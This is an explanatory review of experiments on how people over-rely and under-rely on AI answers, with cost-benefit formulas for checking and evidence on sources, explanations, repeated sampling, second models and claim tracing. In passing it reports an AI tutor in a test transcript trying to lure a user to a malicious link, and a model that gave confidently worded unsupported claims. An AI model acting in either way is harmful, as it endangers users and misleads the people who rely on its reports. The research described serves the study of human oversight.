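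The example works because, in it, effort always produces the right answer. In the experiment, unaided recruiters were right 72% of the time, so effort was a poor substitute for an algorithm that was right 85% of the time. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) makes a similar objection. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm would have done about 11 points better by accepting all its recommendations, so on this view they relied on it too little rather than too much.

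The evidence that the better algorithm led to worse decisions is also weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, the group with the weaker algorithm did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Collins points out that the instructions also differed in tone. They described one algorithm as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

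The figures for the weaker algorithm are hard to reconcile. If recruiters followed 53% of its recommendations and were right 75.4% of the time, they must have rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations while accepting 69% of its right ones. That would be remarkable for people who were right 72% of the time on their own. Perhaps the paper's definition of "following" excludes some decisions that matched the algorithm's.

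### The same finished work from better models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) asked a similar question about language models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, such as revising a report or analysing a test of two product designs. Most were randomly assigned one of 13 language models, and experts graded the finished work out of 7. The experts also graded answers the models produced alone. The grades below are for the tasks that needed no outside software tools.

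Working alone, the models improved by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The weaker ones scored 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest 5 to 6. People without a model averaged 3.5. People with one averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, which means they improved the weaker models' work but made the strongest models' work worse.

A grade of 5 or better doubled participants' pay from $15 to $30. Many participants with the strongest models could have earned this bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Merali suggests that people can't improve work far above their own standard and instead lower it towards that standard. Participants may also have asked the models for less than the researcher did when testing them alone, much as patients left out symptoms.

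Across all the tasks, people finished about 8% faster for each year newer their model was. This fits the idea that people put in less effort when the AI is better, but a better draft also needs less work. The experiment did not measure how many of a model's errors people accepted, so it can't show that they became careless.

### When errors become rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes this *prevalence effect* in people who label data, such as possible cases of fraud or medical abnormalities. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research in which detection declines as the signal gets rarer and as people watch for longer, a pattern that psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. This research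 is not about chatbot users, who usually read an answer because they want it rather than to look for errors.

Some of the drop in checking is deliberate. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when they were confident in the AI. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. Checking less can be sensible. If an undetected error does harm $L$ and the error rate is $e$, a check that always finds the error is worth making only when it takes less effort than $eL$, with effort and harm measured in the same units.

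An employer may still want every answer checked. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that vigilance becomes harder and more expensive to motivate as AI gets more reliable. Suppose a check takes effort the worker values at 20 cents and always catches any error, and the worker earns a bonus only for catching one. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $2 per error when 10% of answers are wrong, and at least $10 when 2% are.

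Users can be better off with a more accurate model even if they catch a smaller share of its errors, as in the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong model. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, someone who stops checking altogether will accept 2 wrong answers per 100. They would be worse off only if they had previously caught more than 80% of the errors, far more than participants caught in most of the experiments described so far. Users are more likely to end up worse off in jobs where careful checking used to catch nearly every error, or where the remaining errors are much more serious.

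### How slowly experience teaches an error rate

Even a user who checks every answer needs a long time to learn how often a good model is wrong. If errors are independent, a model with error rate $e$ has probability $(1-e)^n$ of giving $n$ correct answers in a row. For 20 answers, that is 67% for a model that is wrong 2% of the time and 12% for one that is wrong 10% of the time. A perfect run of 20 is some evidence that the model is the better one, but about one in eight users of the worse model would also see a perfect run.

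A user has to check many answers to establish that a system's error rate is low. After 30 checked answers without an error, error rates up to about 10% are still plausible at the usual 95% level, because $(1-e)^{30} = 0.05$ when $e$ is about 0.10. To rule out rates above 2%, the user would need about 150 right answers in a row.

Comparing two models is harder still. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, a user needs roughly

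$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

checked answers from each model.

| Error rates of the two models | Checked answers needed from each |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | about 20 |
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 2% and 10% | about 140 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |

Someone who checked five answers a day would need eight weeks to tell a model with a 2% error rate from one with a 10% error rate, and well over a year to tell 2% from 4%.

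That is a strict standard, and a user who only wants to pick the better model needs less evidence. After 20 checked answers from each, the 2% model will have made fewer errors than the 10% model about 77% of the time. They will be tied about 17% of the time, and the worse model will look better about 6% of the time. If a model's error rate must be either 2% or 10%, one error is as much evidence for 10% as 19 right answers are for 2%, so it makes sense for trust to fall faster after an error than it rises after a right answer.

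Most users don't check every answer, so the errors they notice can give them a false idea of how often a model is wrong. If people notice every error from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, but only a fifth of the errors from one that is wrong 10% of the time, both will seem to be wrong 2% of the time, however long people use them.

Seeing whether a model agrees with one's own opinion is a weak substitute for checking its answers. By the earlier formula, someone who is right on 80% of two-choice questions will agree with a model that errs 2% of the time on 78.8% of them, and with one that errs 10% of the time on 74%. Detecting that difference takes about 1,200 questions per model, and users must also assume that they are right more often than not to conclude that the model they agree with more is the more accurate one.

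A model's error rate also varies by subject, as in the tenancy-law example. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes models that are highly competent on some questions and error-prone on others, often ones that look alike. Experience with one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to another. If two models had error rates of 2% and 10% in tax, cookery and spreadsheets, a user would need to check about 140 answers from each model on each subject to compare them in all three. Developers may also replace a model before anyone has checked that many answers. GPT-4.5, the model Jones and colleagues tested, was already deprecated when their paper appeared.

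## Which checks help people catch errors

Checking an answer takes time or money, so it pays only if it is likely enough to prevent a loss. If a model is wrong with probability $e$, a check catches a wrong answer with probability $c$, an uncaught error costs $L$ and the check costs $k$, then checking pays when

$$e\,c\,L > k.$$

Suppose an uncaught error would cost $500, and a $10 check catches 80% of errors. At an error rate of 10%, each check prevents $40 in losses on average, which is more than it costs. The check breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%, and at 1% it prevents only $4 in losses.

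A user who can't tell the 1% model from the 10% model can't apply this rule. If they assume both are wrong 5% of the time, they will check everything and lose an average of $6 on each answer from the better model. If they assume 1% for both, they will check nothing and lose an average of $30 on each answer from the worse one. They need an outside measure of error, such as test results on similar questions. A rough measure is enough, because it only has to show whether the model's error rate is above or below 2.5%. To establish for themselves that the rate is below 2.5%, though, users would need to check about 120 answers and find no errors. Wording that matches a model's internal confidence could also help them decide which answers to check first.

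A check can also lead people to reject right answers. If it does so with probability $f$, and rejecting a right answer costs $M$, the rule becomes

$$e\,c\,L - (1-e)\,f\,M > k.$$

Suppose people using the check reject 5% of right answers, and each rejection also costs $500. At an error rate of 10%, these false alarms cost an average of $22.50 per check, which reduces the net gain from $30 to $7.50. An experiment therefore has to measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance to show whether a check is worthwhile.

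### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants each answer eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta's answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without links to three sources. They chose trivia questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

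The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User accuracy in the experiment | User accuracy if the model were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

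Sources alone reduced over-reliance by 10 points, and under-reliance did not rise. Explanations reduced under-reliance but slightly increased over-reliance.

Whether sources or explanations help more depends on the model's accuracy. At these acceptance rates, sources alone give better results than explanations alone only if the model is wrong more than about 25% of the time. With a more accurate model, the additional right answers people reject when given sources outweigh the additional wrong answers they catch. The 25% threshold is a rough extrapolation, because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer tended to look more plausible than the right one.

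Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people did open one, they spent about a minute longer on the question and accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% when they didn't. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, but if opening a source explains the whole difference, it helped people catch about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers. If the extra minute is worth 25 cents, roughly what participants earned, and the model is wrong 10% of the time, opening a source is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $20.

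Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't added the contradictions themselves, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the questions. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers more often. Most people in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed contradictions, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors.

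Questioning the model further helped little in a preliminary study with 16 people. Each person answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using suggested prompts, such as one asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Explanations may also discourage people from looking at the evidence. Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources for 28% of answers without an explanation and 24% of those with one, although the difference could be due to chance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier by putting two evidence documents in the same window as an AI system's verdict on a factual claim. Its 208 participants found the evidence more useful than anything else on the screen, but used it less when they also had an explanation. Every group could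 open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance.

### Who checks, and when

Some people check nearly everything and others check nothing. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on half of them. They could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer the chatbot gave. Over-reliance and under-reliance both persisted, but everyone had web access, so the experiment can't show whether access reduced either.

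Participants who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but those who visited ordinary web pages did not. This is weak evidence against web search, because the researchers chose questions with conflicting sources. They also used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so people who searched were likely to find the same mistake.

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and warm language. Liao and Sundar found a similar effect in *Chat but Verify*, where a health assistant gave 477 participants false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational.

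Liao and Sundar also tested three aids to checking: a warning icon, an optional verification button and a button that people had to click before continuing. A fourth group had none of these. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that they were also less likely to accept the false claims. The icon alone had no such effect. Nearly half of participants clicked the button when it was optional.

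Over-reliance fell among people who clicked the button to make the check, although they may already have been more sceptical. The assistant never gave a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the button helped people spot errors or just made them doubt everything, which would increase under-reliance.

### Several answers to one question

A model that gives different answers to the same question is probably uncertain, but readers can see this only if the interface shows more than one answer. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university either one or ten GPT-4 answers to a question. They found no significant differences in trust. They didn't measure whether people accepted the answers, so the study can't show whether over-reliance fell or under-reliance rose. In interviews, some participants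 took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy, and one thought differing answers made the model look knowledgeable.

The majority answer can also be wrong. One puzzle asked who has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers, so the answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers the paper shows, eight begin by naming Keira.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't help people catch an error if the model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a *self-consistent error*. They sampled 15 more answers to each science or trivia question that a model got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer.

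A check that treats agreement among a model's answers as a sign of accuracy gives its highest confidence to self-consistent errors, which the model repeats each time. If the model repeats a share $r$ of its right answers just as consistently, those answers tie with the errors and its other right answers rank below them, so the AUC is $r/2$. If it repeated all its right answers that consistently, the AUC would still be only 0.5, which is chance. Tan and colleagues measured AUCs from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

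Asking a model the same question again may become less useful for catching errors as models improve. In two families of models from 2024, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, which stay the same when the question is repeated. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 10 of each. Asking again could expose up to 75% of the small model's errors but only up to 50% of the large model's.

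A different model is a better check, because it may not share the mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But models tend to fail on the same questions. Sánchez's document audit tested six models, which were right on roughly three-quarters of the questions. The average correlation between pairs of models in which questions they got right was 0.43, or 0.21 under his provisional regrading.

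If two models each have error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\varphi$, the probability that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

$$e + \varphi(1-e).$$

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is 29% with the lower correlation and 49% with the higher one, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The second model can still expose an error by giving a different wrong answer, but the user then has to find the right answer elsewhere.

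### Two likely answers, or a question in parts

People might contribute most when the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Some questions tested knowledge or reading comprehension, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model answered 46 of the 122 correctly.

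| Help | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Model's two likeliest answers, with explanations | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance, because participants adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But the suggestions didn't make people less accurate on those questions, and a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance. No group saw just one answer, so the experiment can't show whether a second option makes people more critical. Participants often stuck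 with the first suggestion even when the second was right.

For the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts and answered them. It asked the participant for input on any part where its confidence was below 80%, then combined the results into a final answer. This help didn't significantly improve accuracy whether the model was right or wrong, so the asymmetry didn't appear. When the model was right, accuracy was 8 points lower than without help, although that could be chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that people rely on the model less when they don't see its answers, but the interface they describe did show its proposed answer to each part.

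Splitting a question into parts worked best when the answer needed several separate facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year a particular politician was born. It failed on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split the question into ten parts about topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none of them covered whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. A person who checks only the parts a model has chosen can't catch a mistake in how it chose them.

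Even on the wider set of 952 questions, the model made few errors that people could correct. It was right on 68.9% of the questions, and on another 8.9% it was wrong but unaided people were right. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore have reached about 78%. The best rule, which was based on confidence, reached 69.3%.

### Tracing each claim to its source

An answer can mix true and false claims, so one correct part is weak evidence that the rest is correct. When Sánchez was preparing his paper with Claude Fable 5, the model gave him accurate tables of his results and three unsupported claims about the study, all in the same confident tone. He discovered the problem by checking the original documents after the model's account of the experimental design didn't make sense.

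He recommends giving each claim a *receipt*, a pointer to a specific passage that someone else can open and check. A citation alone is not enough, because a model can cite a real document that doesn't support the claim. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes an audit that splits each reply into single claims, compares each claim with its cited source, and records whether that source is credible.

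"The Suez Canal opened in 1859 under Ferdinand de Lesseps" contains two claims, one about the year and one about the person. A history of the canal would confirm that de Lesseps was in charge, but it would give 1859 as the year digging began. A reader who only searched the page for the date would miss the error, so the check works only if they read what happened that year.

Tracing every claim in a long answer is a lot of work. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. If exactly one of the 20 is false, a reader who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. It makes sense to start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were false.

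Tracing claims to their sources also misses errors in the sources, and a receipt may point to an outdated version of a document. Even when every claim is well supported, the conclusion may not follow from them. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing claim has no source to look up. Both works audit models rather than their users, so they don't show how many more errors people would catch by tracing claims.

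### Running code and recomputing figures

Some checks don't depend on how convincing an answer sounds. Anyone who divides Theta's population figure for Brazil (213 million) by its figure for South America (430 million) gets about 50%, which is less than two-thirds. The calculation takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of South America, but it tests only whether the figures support the conclusion. If Theta had put Brazil's population at 300 million, the result would have been about 70%, and the wrong answer would have passed unless the reader looked up the populations.

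Running a program likewise tests only the cases someone tries. If a program fails on a share $q$ of possible inputs, $n$ randomly chosen tests have probability $1-(1-q)^n$ of exposing a failure. For a program that fails on 1% of inputs, 20 tests have an 18% chance of finding the fault and 300 have a 95% chance. People usually write only a few tests, often simple ones, so they can accept a wrong program even after running it, as many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. A program can also pass every test and do the wrong job if the person who wrote the tests misunderstood the task and the model's program contains the same mistake.

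Automatic tests cost almost nothing to repeat. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, an error could cost $500, and a check catches 80% of errors, the check is worth up to $4. A $10 check would cost more than it saves on average, but a set of tests that a computer can run for a few cents would not.
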